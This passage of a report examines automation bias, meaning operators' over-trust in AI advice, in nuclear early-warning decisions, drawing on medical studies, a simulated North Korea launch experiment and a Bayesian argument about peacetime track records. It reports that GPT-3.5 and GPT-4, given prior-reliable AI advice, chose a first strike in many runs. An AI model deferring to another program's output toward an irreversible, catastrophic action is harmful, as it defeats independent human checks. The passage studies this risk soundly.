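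A program can also mislead people when it fails to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median recall fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually large share of AI errors. If officers react similarly, a program that misses an attack could make them less likely to notice it.

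People may defer to human advisers just as much. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Training may not solve the problem. Forty-four doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them wrong suggestions. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

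### A simulated decision to launch

An online experiment for an undergraduate thesis tested automation bias in a nuclear crisis. Its 113 participants worked through five imaginary confrontations between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators and a time limit of one minute and 45 seconds. They estimated the chance of a North Korean launch and decided whether to strike first. After each of the first four scenarios, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

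One group had no AI advice. A second saw risk assessments, supposedly from an AI, that were reliable in the first four scenarios. A third saw similar advice that was badly wrong once. In the fifth scenario, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended striking first.

| Group | Share who launched a first strike in the fifth scenario |
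|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice, reliable until then | 31.4% |
| AI advice, badly wrong once before | 9.1% |

With groups of about this size, the first two rows differ by roughly eight people. About two-thirds of the participants reported no relevant expertise, and only one scenario tested the bias. A real crisis could make people more careful because the stakes are high, or more dependent on the program because they are stressed and overloaded with data. No group received the same advice from a human, so the result may reflect trust in any adviser with a good record.

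Seeing the AI fail seems to have protected the third group, which suggests that crews should see their software fail in training. But that group also had better evidence that the AI was unreliable, so some of its caution was good judgement. Training would need to teach officers when to doubt the software, because doubting all its warnings would be dangerous too.

The experiment also tested two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the participants' place, with ten runs in each condition. Without advice, neither model launched in the fifth scenario. With advice that had been reliable until then, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of its ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Newer models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat a second program as an independent check if it can see the first one's answer.

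### Trust built in peacetime

Four good forecasts were enough to influence some participants, and a warning crew might see a program give the right answer for years. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, argue that a program that frequently and correctly reports "no attack" will lead its operators to overestimate its accuracy. They expect this overestimation to be worse when operators see the program's verdict without the radar data behind it.

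A peacetime record without false alarms is evidence that a program rarely raises them in peacetime, but not that it will rarely raise them in a crisis. Suppose two programs would each catch 99% of attacks, and each has run for ten peacetime years without a false alarm, so a crew could not tell from those records which program it had. In one week of a crisis, the first program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm and the second has a 1 in 10 chance. If the chance of an attack that week is 1 in 100, an alarm from the first program is about 91% likely to be real, and an alarm from the second is about 9% likely to be.

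Officers who can consult the sensors directly, as they did in November 1979, have some protection. But they may also trust a program's untested assessment of an attack after watching it detect test launches correctly.
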